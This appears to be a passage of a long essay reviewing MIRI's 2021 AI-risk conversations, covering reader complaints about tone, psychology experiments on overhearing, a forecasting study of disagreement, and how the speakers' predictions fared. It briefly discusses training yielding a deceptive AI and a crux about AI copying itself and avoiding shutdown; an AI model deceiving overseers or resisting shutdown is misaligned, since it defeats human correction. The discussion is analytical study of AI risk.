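Vaniver's example came from the argument about Covid-19. When Ngo suggested that governments might restrict dangerous technology at enormous cost, Yudkowsky accused him of looking for "exactly the right abstract gloss" to put on a massive failure. Vaniver did not think Ngo had really responded to this. Vaniver argued that if governments behaved as Ngo suggested, there would be no gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

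Ngo answered in a comment under the log that governments had in fact banned this research, though only temporarily. He thought strong forces oppose new technology without being rational about which technology to oppose. He was open to arguments that these forces would not matter for AI, but thought somebody had to make those arguments. Vaniver found the answer reasonable but in March was still "a little stuck" on the original exchange, because "the subject got changed" before the two men had dealt with it.

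The speakers also sometimes dropped a subject too early because they agreed. On 5 September Ngo said that genes cannot pass on what parents have learned, and Yudkowsky did not dispute it. A reader, Wentworth, argued that most of the human genome is junk, so evolution had room to pass on more knowledge if that was useful. Another reader replied that junk needs no upkeep, whereas natural selection has to keep removing harmful mutations from useful genes. Wentworth answered that each useful gene needs a fixed amount of upkeep, but that this does not limit how many there can be. Ngo then said his claim would be refuted if it turned out that passing on more knowledge would not have been very useful. He admitted that evolution has given newborn deer the ability to walk, but pointed out that deer presumably had a very long time to evolve it.

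One reader could not find the argument for a central claim in the debate, that nobody can easily make a powerful planner safe, and asked for someone to rephrase it. The reader asked why rewarding an AI for aligned answers would not make it aligned in general, if rewarding it for competent answers makes it competent in general. Another commenter replied that almost any complex, long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage alignment, and even a nearly correct one can fail. The reader came round to this view after comparing the AI to people whose values change when they gain power. The explanation took a few paragraphs, but the reader had not managed to get it from the transcripts.

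Christiano offered a tentative explanation for why so many threads ended inconclusively. He suggested that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold in every plausible future, so a scenario that breaks one seems obviously improbable to him. The other person sees it as one scenario among many, unlikely only because any detailed scenario is. Christiano thought that asking each of them for a mainline, the future they most expect, would not help much, because any specific future either side describes is improbable too.

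### Who is speaking, and to whom

MIRI's colours don't always show whose view is being stated. In the running notes, Ngo labelled some entries "Eliezer, summarized by Richard", and Yudkowsky then commented on them, so a reader has to distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Ngo's account of it. An early machine-read version had no colours and used the same voice for everyone. One listener asked for a different voice for each person, though a member of the team behind that version found it easy to follow as it was.

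It can also be unclear whom a speaker is answering. One commenter in the March thread had mixed feelings about Yudkowsky's habit of matching a remark to a familiar pattern and replying to whatever he thinks produces the pattern, which is only sometimes what the other person was thinking. Raemon replied with a case where such a diagnosis had been right. Someone had kept telling him he was biased, and he had resisted because he could see that his reasons were good, but he eventually realised that he was biased as well.

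### Tone

Commenters made the charge of condescension in most detail when discussing Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue about forecasting AGI from biology. One reader thought the content was important but found the post very hard to read because of its style. The reader noticed, but did not endorse, a half-formed argument behind this reaction: so many careful people are unlikely to be making such stupid mistakes, so Yudkowsky is probably caricaturing them and deserves less trust on other points. A second commenter thought the dialogue got much of its force from a deliberately stupid character whom Yudkowsky could talk down to, and a third found it more entertaining for the same reason.

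The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Yudkowsky's tone, though he called the result "super annoying". He thought Yudkowsky was trying to convey one central insight that nobody had managed to state briefly, and that the condescension and repetition help readers work out what kind of thinking produces his conclusions. He thought removing them would hide information and take Yudkowsky far more effort. Another commenter thought Mowshowitz was reading too much into the tone, because Yudkowsky's older writing is careful not to insult people. This commenter attributed the tone to Yudkowsky's despair after 13 years of failing to get the idea across.

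Readers can infer from a blunt tone how confident a writer is and which mistakes he considers elementary, but not whether he is right. When others urged the first reader to judge the arguments and ignore the author, the reader pointed out that Yudkowsky claims to have reasons he cannot express. Readers who cannot inspect those reasons have to estimate how likely he is to have good ones, and how he treats opponents is part of the evidence.

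Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, made a different objection to a passage in the last log, where Yudkowsky introduced himself as "a time-traveler" from a world where the early hopes for alignment had predictably failed. Turner knew this was a joke, but he thought it pushed readers towards a belief in an invalid way, by asking them to imagine the testimony of someone who had survived the disaster. It had almost worked on him, and he had to make an effort to disregard it. He thought people should claim to have experienced something only if they had. His complaint would apply equally to an optimist who claimed to have visited a future where everything went well.

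The angriest criticism came from the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, in the comments on the anonymous September chat that MIRI published just before the series. In what he called a rant, he accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work and of treating everyone else in the field as fakers. He said he kept having to reassure stressed newcomers that they did not need to master decision theory. He also thought nobody had given a good argument that *prosaic alignment* (making AI safe with roughly current machine learning methods) was impossible.

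Bensinger welcomed the disagreement but objected that Shimi had mixed his feelings with false claims. MIRI was paying for some of the work Shimi admired, and Yudkowsky had praised several of the researchers to whom Shimi compared him unfavorably. Shimi first asked people to read his judgments as if they began with "I feel like". After Ngo persuaded him to, he apologized for his tone and framing, which he called "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He maintained that the underlying issues mattered and linked to people who had explained them better.

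A later commenter regretted the apology and called it "an unhealthy obeisance". The commenter thought Yudkowsky's writing often exploits readers' intellectual insecurity, for instance by praising his own expertise or presenting other people's ideas as ones he had already had. The commenter considered anger a rational response to this, and promised to support these claims in an essay.

### What a raw log preserves

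The lack of editing made the transcripts tiring to read, but it also let readers see explanations fail. An essayist would probably have deleted Yudkowsky's example of 27 × 18 and the rectangle, since he conceded at once that Codex had spoiled it. Because it stayed in, a reader could try the multiplication and the area question on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The model answered both correctly after the reader added one hand-picked example before the questions. The test was small and the prompt favourable, but the result bears directly on how deep the model's abilities were.

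Yudkowsky found it hard to explain his view to people who did not share his assumptions, and the LessWrong moderator who curated the first log valued it partly because it at least showed how large the gap between them was. Mowshowitz compared the whole series to training data, from which readers could learn to predict what Yudkowsky would say about a new case. On this view, readers need many examples, including repetitive ones. The commenter who thought Yudkowsky had despaired agreed that readers have to do much of the work themselves, but found it far easier with a rough outline.

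Even a commenter critical of MIRI wanted more transcripts. The commenter suggested that MIRI's senior staff spend an hour each month working on a problem such as corrigibility, pay somebody to transcribe the session, and post the result without promising to answer comments. These transcripts would show researchers working on a problem, whereas the 2021 logs mostly show them disagreeing about how hard the problem is.

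### Remedies

Yudkowsky himself proposed that both men state their positions first, but not until November, when most of the talks were over. Ngo had already tried something similar with his written case, and Rice's difficulty with it suggests that a position paper also needs to begin with its conclusion. When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again in October, Ngo opened with questions.

Rice mainly proposed firmer moderation. Rice liked the way Soares framed the debate but wished he had been more forceful in choosing topics and keeping the speakers on AI itself. Soares had raised both of the questions that Rice took to be the main cruxes, which were whether AI that is not yet frightening could end the danger and whether people will have a long time to study such AI. Soares intervened more in the conversation with Shah, but the speakers never seem to have given a moderator control of the agenda.

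Readers wrote some of the personal summaries that Bensinger had asked for. Rice completed entries for two logs and left the one on "Takeoff Speeds" blank. Daniel Kokotajlo and another commenter paraphrased part of the first debate, suggesting that the disagreement might depend on how simple corrigibility is. In their paraphrase, training a capable AI could produce corrigibility fairly easily if it is simple, but might produce a deceptive AI if it is not. Robert Miles read Shah's summary aloud for the podcast edition of the Alignment Newsletter (2022) in January.

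An audio version with a different voice for each speaker took much longer. Soon after the first log appeared, somebody offered about $230 for one. The machine-reading team estimated that it would take one to four hours of tedious work but had nobody to manage it. In December 2021 finm proposed that volunteers read the parts aloud together, or at least record the two or three most notable conversations. Six people offered to help within about a week. One supporter guaranteed up to $1,500 for good readings, at $20 an hour for up to five hours of work per hour of audio. At that rate, 14 hours of audio would have cost $1,400, plus the cost of a microphone. The proposal doesn't seem to have led to a full recording. Barnett, who had commented on it the day after it appeared, posted a link to his AI-voiced edition on the same page in October 2025.

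## Experiments on overheard conversation and structured disagreement

Someone who reads the logs is an *overhearer*, a person who can follow a conversation but cannot take part in it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared overhearers with *addressees*, the people a speaker is talking to. Their experiments use much simpler conversations than the MIRI logs. Listeners usually have to identify which picture the speaker means, so researchers can count how often each listener is right.

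### Why overhearers understand less

In an experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989), one person described abstract shapes to a partner, who had to identify them. Overhearers listened to a recording and tried to identify the same shapes. They heard every word but still made more mistakes than the partners. Some could stop and restart the tape as often as they liked, but this did not help. According to *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, overhearers who heard the whole game did better than those who started in the third round.

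Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already proposed an explanation. A speaker offers a description, and the partner accepts it or prompts a better one. They revise it until both accept it, with as little joint effort as possible. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this process *grounding*. Suppose a speaker says "the skater", the partner asks "With one leg up?", and the speaker says yes. The pair moves on to the next shape while an overhearer who mistook the leg for an arm is still looking for the skater.

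Partners also develop a shorthand. In recordings made at the University of Edinburgh, speakers whose partners could reply used about 29 words the first time they described a shape and an average of 6.6 the eighth time. Speakers who got no replies started with about the same number but still used about 18 the eighth time.

If this explanation is right, a newcomer to the logs will have the most trouble where the two experts agree, as when Ngo and Yudkowsky quickly agreed about what genes can pass on. A disagreement should be easier to follow, because a dissatisfied partner keeps asking for more, as Ngo did about expected utility theory.

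It also helps explain why the anonymous reader who asked about theorem provers made more progress in the March 2022 question thread, where replies were addressed to the reader, than with the logs.

### Outsiders reading a chat

The experiment by Boyce and colleagues, published in 2025, resembles the logs more closely because its participants read typed conversations. The researchers took transcripts from earlier games in which players described twelve abstract shapes to each other through a chat box. They showed 60 outsiders one short exchange at a time and asked which shape the players meant. The outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The original players did better, but outsiders could still understand much of their private language.

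A second experiment, also with 60 people, used games in which the players had either much more or much less freedom to reply. The outsiders again scored well above chance, but found descriptions from the last round somewhat harder than those from the first. The odds of a right answer fell by an estimated 36%, which would lower a success rate of 62% to about 51%.

Longer descriptions helped the outsiders very little. The outsiders did much better when a description resembled the ones other players had used for the same shape. If this carries over to the logs, Yudkowsky's long explanations of consequentialism would help a newcomer less than a short one in terms other researchers also use. The shape also made more difference than who was looking at it, so some ideas in the logs may be hard for almost everyone.

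Boyce and colleagues cite earlier work in which outsiders did better when they heard descriptions in their original order rather than in reverse, and when the descriptions came from one game rather than ten. This supports MIRI's decision to keep the logs mostly chronological. A newcomer who starts with the October log has missed the earlier discussion, as Schober and Clark's late arrivals had.

*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) tests AI models that process both images and text on spontaneous conversations about real objects. Overhearers, human or AI, did worse than human addressees. The human overhearers improved as the speakers kept referring to the same objects, but the models did not. A newcomer who keeps reading the MIRI conversations should therefore find the term "pivotal act" easier to understand by the fourth log than in the first.

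These experiments measure whether someone can tell what a speaker is referring to. A reader of the logs also has to judge whether the speaker is right, and nobody can score that judgment. The games last minutes and each description has one correct shape, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky were often trying to work out what they were talking about. A reader has more help than someone listening to a tape, because they can reread and search the text or look up a word, but they still won't find explanations that neither speaker typed.

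### Dialogue compared with monologue

Jean Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearing a conversation helped listeners more than hearing one person speak alone. The listeners heard descriptions of *tangrams*, figures made from a few geometric pieces, and tried to pick out the right ones. They chose more accurately when the speaker's partner had been free to reply than when the partner had to keep quiet.

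She suggested that a second speaker offers a second way of seeing the figure. An overhearer who cannot see the figure as a duck may recognise it when the second speaker calls it a chicken. She also noticed that the conversations contained more words such as "well" and "oh", which may help listeners follow changes of direction.

The Edinburgh researchers repeated the comparison with 72 students and found the same advantage. It held even for the eighth description of a figure, when the two partners had usually settled on a single name and there was almost no reply to hear. This counts against the idea that overhearers need to hear both perspectives at the time. The researchers thought that a name that had already satisfied a partner might simply be clearer. The cause is less well established than the advantage itself, because Fox Tree, Tolins and Zeamer (2018) examined that explanation in *Overhearing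 Dialogues and Monologues* and rejected it, concluding that the terms partners agree on are not objectively better.

The result suggests that a newcomer should find Yudkowsky easier to follow in conversation with Ngo than in a monologue. Ngo's attempt to put Yudkowsky's view in his own words gave readers a second perspective, as the chicken did. But the monologues in these experiments were spontaneous speech, and most people who want to avoid the logs would read an edited essay, such as Scott Alexander's retelling, whose author had time to remove false starts and define terms. The experiments don't show that a conversation is easier to follow than a good essay.

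### Watching a tutor at work

Michelene Chi, who studies how people learn, has tested overhearing with a more demanding subject. In *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, Chi and Roy (2006) ranked one-to-one tutoring as the most effective way to learn, followed by working with another student. They listed watching someone else learn as a possible third way, but noted that earlier studies of it had inconsistent results.

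*Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (Chi, Roy and Hausmann, 2008) compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. Some students worked one-on-one with a tutor. Others watched a video of a tutoring session, either in pairs or alone, and the rest studied without a video, again in pairs or alone. The pairs who watched the video learned as much as the tutored students. While watching, the pairs worked on the same problems as the student in the video, so they could compare each step with their own attempt.

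In *Why students learn more from dialogue*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian report two later studies of college-age students. Pairs who watched videos of tutoring learned more than pairs who watched videos of a lecture, and again did as well as the students being tutored in the videos. Younger students have benefited less reliably. In one study of 40 younger students, those who watched tutoring learned less than those who received it, and no more than those who watched a monologue. This may be because the students watching tutoring said little of substance to each other. Among 60 students at a junior high school in China, students learned more from tutoring videos than from monologues only if they watched in pairs.

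The kind of question in the conversation also matters. Driscoll, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Vicarious learning*, had students overhear sessions with a computer-animated tutor and then write down what they had learned. Students wrote more, and more of it was relevant, when deep questions introduced the material than when the tutor delivered a monologue. No other differences between versions of the session were significant, so adding a second voice did not by itself significantly improve what students wrote.

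These studies are more useful to a newcomer in practice than the tangram experiments. They suggest reading the logs with someone else, stopping at each hard question, and trying to answer it before reading the expert's answer. Shah's question about why a capable AI would have a bad goal is a good place to try this. Most readers presumably went through all twelve logs alone, which is the method with the weakest results.

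The logs also lack two things that the physics videos had. In the videos, a tutor corrects a beginner's mistakes. Ngo was already an expert, so his mistakes, if they were mistakes, were not the ones a beginner would make. The physics students also had problems with known answers, whereas Yudkowsky had not worked out the homework exercises he thought people needed.

### An eight-week argument about AI risk

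The people in these experiments wanted to identify the same shape or solve the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a study much closer to the MIRI conversations in subject and purpose. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

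The study followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Critics thought the superforecasters might not have heard the best arguments or spent long enough on them, and the institute designed the new study partly to test this.

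The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had suggested many of them. The organisers chose people on both sides partly because they were easy to work with.

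The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky. Over eight weeks the two sides argued on a private forum. They also met in pairs for a video call every two weeks, during which each person summarised the other's view and the pair looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls, started forum threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when a discussion turned combative. They had much more control than Soares had in 2021. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

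The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
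| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Almost all of the narrowing on the main question came from the concerned side, and little of it was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 shortly before the study. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

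The last three rows show that the sceptics expected very capable AI systems this century and thought severe harm quite likely in the end. But they expected both the harm and the loss of human control to come much later.

### Understanding without agreement

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups wrote that sceptics think extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that concerned people think alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition makes developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups disagreed.

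This is an easier test than the one Shah faced when he sent his draft to Yudkowsky. Nobody in the study had to write a summary that the person it described would accept. The organisers never asked participants whether the other group understood them, though some volunteered that it did not. In the logs, Shah could have listed Yudkowsky's main points long before he discovered he had misread one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach, and Ngo had recommended aiming for something like it when he told people to try to rederive Yudkowsky's conclusions.

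Much of the remaining disagreement seemed to be about what counts as evidence. The concerned group was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Ngo had much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's reliance on abstractions, so the obstacle was not limited to the two of them or to a chatroom.

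The study predicts that a newcomer who works through both sides will be able to explain each side's case, and that experts who do the same will not converge. It predicts less about what the newcomer will end up believing, because the organisers selected people who already disagreed strongly. Someone with no settled view might be strongly swayed by reading either side.

### How much a crux can settle

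The study also provides evidence about double crux, the search for a shared crux. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people studied for about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

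This makes "crux" a matter of degree. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). An event that would change someone's mind completely but almost certainly won't happen scores low on this measure, although Ngo could reasonably have called it a crux.

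One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if such a finding were made, and concerned participants would worry less if it were not. By participants' own estimates, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

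Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot also see a more than 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. In most cases, therefore, the sceptic's estimate must hardly change, however good the question is.

The two groups also mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about questions on alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent days looking for a bet on such things. Those signs are more relevant to the speed of progress, which they were arguing about, but bets on them would probably do little to settle how dangerous AI is.

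Participants found one unexpected kind of crux very informative: whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of surprising new information. A newcomer who cannot check Yudkowsky's reasoning may sensibly do something similar and watch whether Ngo or Shah comes to agree with him.

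All 22 people followed the same procedure, so the study cannot show whether searching for cruxes works better than ordinary debate. The earlier tournament is only a rough comparison because it involved different people, who had many other questions to discuss. The sides hardly changed their views in either the study or the tournament.

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration on their own research report more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of such scientists in which about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group explained that they had learned when each side's theory holds. These are self-reports, but unlike most of the speakers in the logs, the scientists could run a study together and look at the result. The nearest equivalent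 in 2021 came when Christiano looked up how much computation the transformer had saved and counted the answer against his own view.

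## How the forecasts made in the conversations turned out

MIRI dated the logs and kept the speakers' hedges, so readers five years later can compare what each speaker expected with what happened. Many of the forecasts have no number or deadline, and some could come true only near the end of the world. The table lists the clearest forecasts.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Stated confidence | Position in December 2026 |
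|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled, wholly or largely** | | | |
| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | AI will be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | At least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Christiano, November 2021 | An AI built beforehand wins gold at an olympiad between 2022 and 2025 | 8% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Christiano, November 2021 | Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | Did not happen |
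| Christiano, 22 September 2021 | A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes before sustained world growth of 7% a year | One in three | Happened in November 2026 |
| Shulman, 21 September 2021 | People's impressions of new language models keep following benchmarks | None given | Held for GPT-4 |
| Christiano, 14 September 2021 | Nvidia cannot keep its high markup on GPUs | None given | Wrong as of 2025 |
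| Christiano, 14 September 2021 | Codex earns under $10 million a year at first, then doubles annually | "Maybe" | Far too low for coding assistants |
| **Still open** | | | |
| Yudkowsky, 5 September 2021 | Stacking more layers will not by itself produce AGI | "Current suspicion" | Developers have added other methods |
| Yudkowsky, 5 September 2021 | Less than five years separate roughly human-level AI from AI that could destroy the world | "Mostly expect" | No agreed starting date |
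| Yudkowsky, 5 September 2021 | AI that could destroy the world comes before the mass-market sale of self-driving cars | Over 50% | Driverless taxis run in several cities |
| Yudkowsky, 14 September 2021 | World growth stays at about 5% a year until the end | "Mainline" | About 3% a year since 2022 |
| Christiano, February 2022 | Real growth exceeds 10% for four years running before 2045 | 25% | Has not begun |

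### Products and prices

Christiano's business forecasts did badly. In the 14 September chat, he said that Nvidia was selling GPUs at a tenfold markup and would lose that markup as competitors caught up. He expected Nvidia's shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost this bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%, but he said he liked it even more for the coming year. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, then rose from about 65% in the fiscal year ending January 2022 to about 75% three years later. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Yudkowsky said he had no counterprediction, so he gets no credit for this outcome.

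The Codex forecast was too low. Revenue that started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have reached $160 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached a revenue rate of $1 billion a year six months after its general release. This jump counts against Christiano, though Yudkowsky would have won their proposed bet only because its terms gave him every outcome outside Christiano's forecast.

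Shulman did better than Yudkowsky on GPT-4. Yudkowsky trusted people's impressions of a model's intelligence more than benchmarks, which he thought developers would learn to game. In the log of 22 September by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra described him as doubting that people would find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people clearly did find it more coherent. Yudkowsky's own wording had been more cautious than Cotra's description, so this counts against him only a little.

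### Gold at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six very hard problems over two days, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In a November 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025, and said he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but that same week he looked up old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate to 8%.

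*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of the bet in February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved some olympiad problems. To meet them, an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 olympiads had to win gold at that olympiad under the usual time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He considered the hardest problem a better test of his beliefs, because a program could win gold in a lucky year by mechanically solving geometry and inequality problems that are hard for people. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his 16% for gold, since he would get more credit for a higher number if he was right. After emailing him, Christiano recorded the forecast as exactly 16%.

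Christiano set a rule for which problem would count as the hardest, to avoid choosing it in hindsight. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra while problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, it would be problem 3. The second exception applied in 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems, including problem 6. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it. They could not have met the terms anyway, because they needed two to three days of computation.

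Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result in a comment on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would give no partial credit. The AI had to submit a single proof for each problem, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

In July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had solved five of the olympiad's six problems within the time limit. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs but did not check how the system had produced them. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its model's proofs, and they found that it had solved the same five problems.

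Neither model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics. He lost on gold, but the event he had given 4% did not happen. Manifold closed the market on 9 December, and a commenter on Christiano's post noted that it had resolved to yes with his confirmation.

Christiano had explained part of his error before the result came in. He thought people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and he had competed in the olympiad. Because he had doubled his estimate within a week without seeing any new AI, he didn't think his first guess was good evidence of his ability to forecast AI. But he also wrote that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had imagined a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year when it required 28 points or fewer, but language models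 won it in a year when it required 35.

### How far one result should move a reader

A reader can update by multiplying their odds on the two views by the ratio of the probabilities that Yudkowsky and Christiano gave the event, which is 16% ÷ 8% = 2. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely moves from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, which raises their probability for Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%. Someone who had given his view 20% moves from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the first reader's probability for Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

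Christiano called the factor of two "1 bit" of credit. If an AI won gold, he planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and the second multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by 2.3. He doesn't appear to have said since whether he made these changes.

Doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's view because of the olympiad result is probably too large an update for a reader judging the whole dispute. Yudkowsky and Christiano had each thought about the olympiad for a few hours at most, and Christiano wrote that the forecast mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a leap there would not contradict his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. One commenter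 proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of two, which would move an undecided reader from 50% to 51%. Christiano accepted that doubling was unreasonable as general advice and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets. In November he had considered eight events to which he gave 4% each and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of them happened, the odds in Christiano's favour would rise by a factor of (0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸, or about two. Even if every result favoured the same man by a factor of two, an undecided reader would need seven independent results to become 99% confident in him.

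The ratio also doesn't show how badly both men did. Each thought gold unlikely, and someone who had said 50% would have scored better than either. Many other forecasters were wrong too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up by Mowshowitz, includes a record showing that in July 2021 forecasters' median date for the first AI gold was 2043.

The forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis allow a rougher calculation. AI proved the hypothesis while the world economy was still growing at about 3% a year. Christiano had given a one in three chance of an AI proof before sustained growth of 7%, and Yudkowsky had given a 40% to 65% chance of one before the end of the world. These two events nearly coincide in the future Yudkowsky thought most likely, because growth never reaches 7% in it. Dividing his probability by Christiano's then gives a ratio of between 1.2 and 2 in Yudkowsky's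 favour. This ratio can't simply be multiplied by the olympiad result, since both depend on how quickly AI improved at mathematics.

### What AI mathematics shows about the first session

AI has made the dramatic mathematical progress that Ngo asked about on the first day, without killing everyone. About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* in September 2026.

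This result is consistent with Yudkowsky's model. He told Ngo that it would "plausibly be much easier" to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic, though he said he could be wrong. He also thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it was about as clever as the "village idiot", but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. Ngo deserves somewhat more credit because he expected the result by default.

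Ngo's harder claim was that such a system need not have goals about the outside world. The results of 2026 are a poor test of that claim because they came from general-purpose models working as agents that can also write software. AlphaProof was closer to what Ngo and Yudkowsky had in mind. It wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and combined a language model with the learning method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. Yudkowsky had said that a mathematician built like GPT-3 would need an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to direct its search, and that description fits AlphaProof well.

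A year later Google's model worked in ordinary language from start to finish. OpenAI said that its model was a general reasoning system with no tools and little training specific to the olympiad. Developers had first built a fairly narrow system for mathematics, then surpassed it with more general ones. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that the first systems to become very good at mathematics would have broader abilities too. It doesn't show that mathematical ability required those broader abilities, since companies had commercial reasons to build general models, and it is weak evidence about whether the models have goals of their own.

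### More layers and a dial

Yudkowsky suspected that stacking more layers alone would not lead to "GPT-6 which is a true AGI", and he did not quite think that training such a network by itself would be the first route to AGI. His reason, which turned out to be useful, was that nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply when using it, as they could with MuZero. He expected the dangerous system to have a dial that people could turn up.

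Language models have since acquired something like that dial. Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company's first reasoning model spent seconds on a problem, that its olympiad model spent hours, and that there was much room to go further. OpenAI credited the gold to new work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and on using more computation while the model answers. Google's system also explored several solutions in parallel.

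The word "alone" therefore looks well chosen. But the two sides also disagreed about whether AGI needed another big idea or only greater scale. Reinforcement learning existed long before GPT-3, and developers applied it to much the same kind of network. This supports Yudkowsky's view if it counts as a big idea and Christiano's if it counts as a routine adjustment, but the two never agreed on how to tell the difference.

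### Claims that nobody can test yet

Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years to pass between "weirdly ~human AGI" and an AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. He allowed some chance of being surprised, because he considered this less settled than some of his other beliefs. Testing the claim requires a start date. The five years end in March 2028 if they began with GPT-4 and in 2031 if they began with the agents of 2026, but they may not have begun yet. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Yet models of the same generation outperform most mathematicians on some research problems, so "roughly human" no longer describes a single level of ability.

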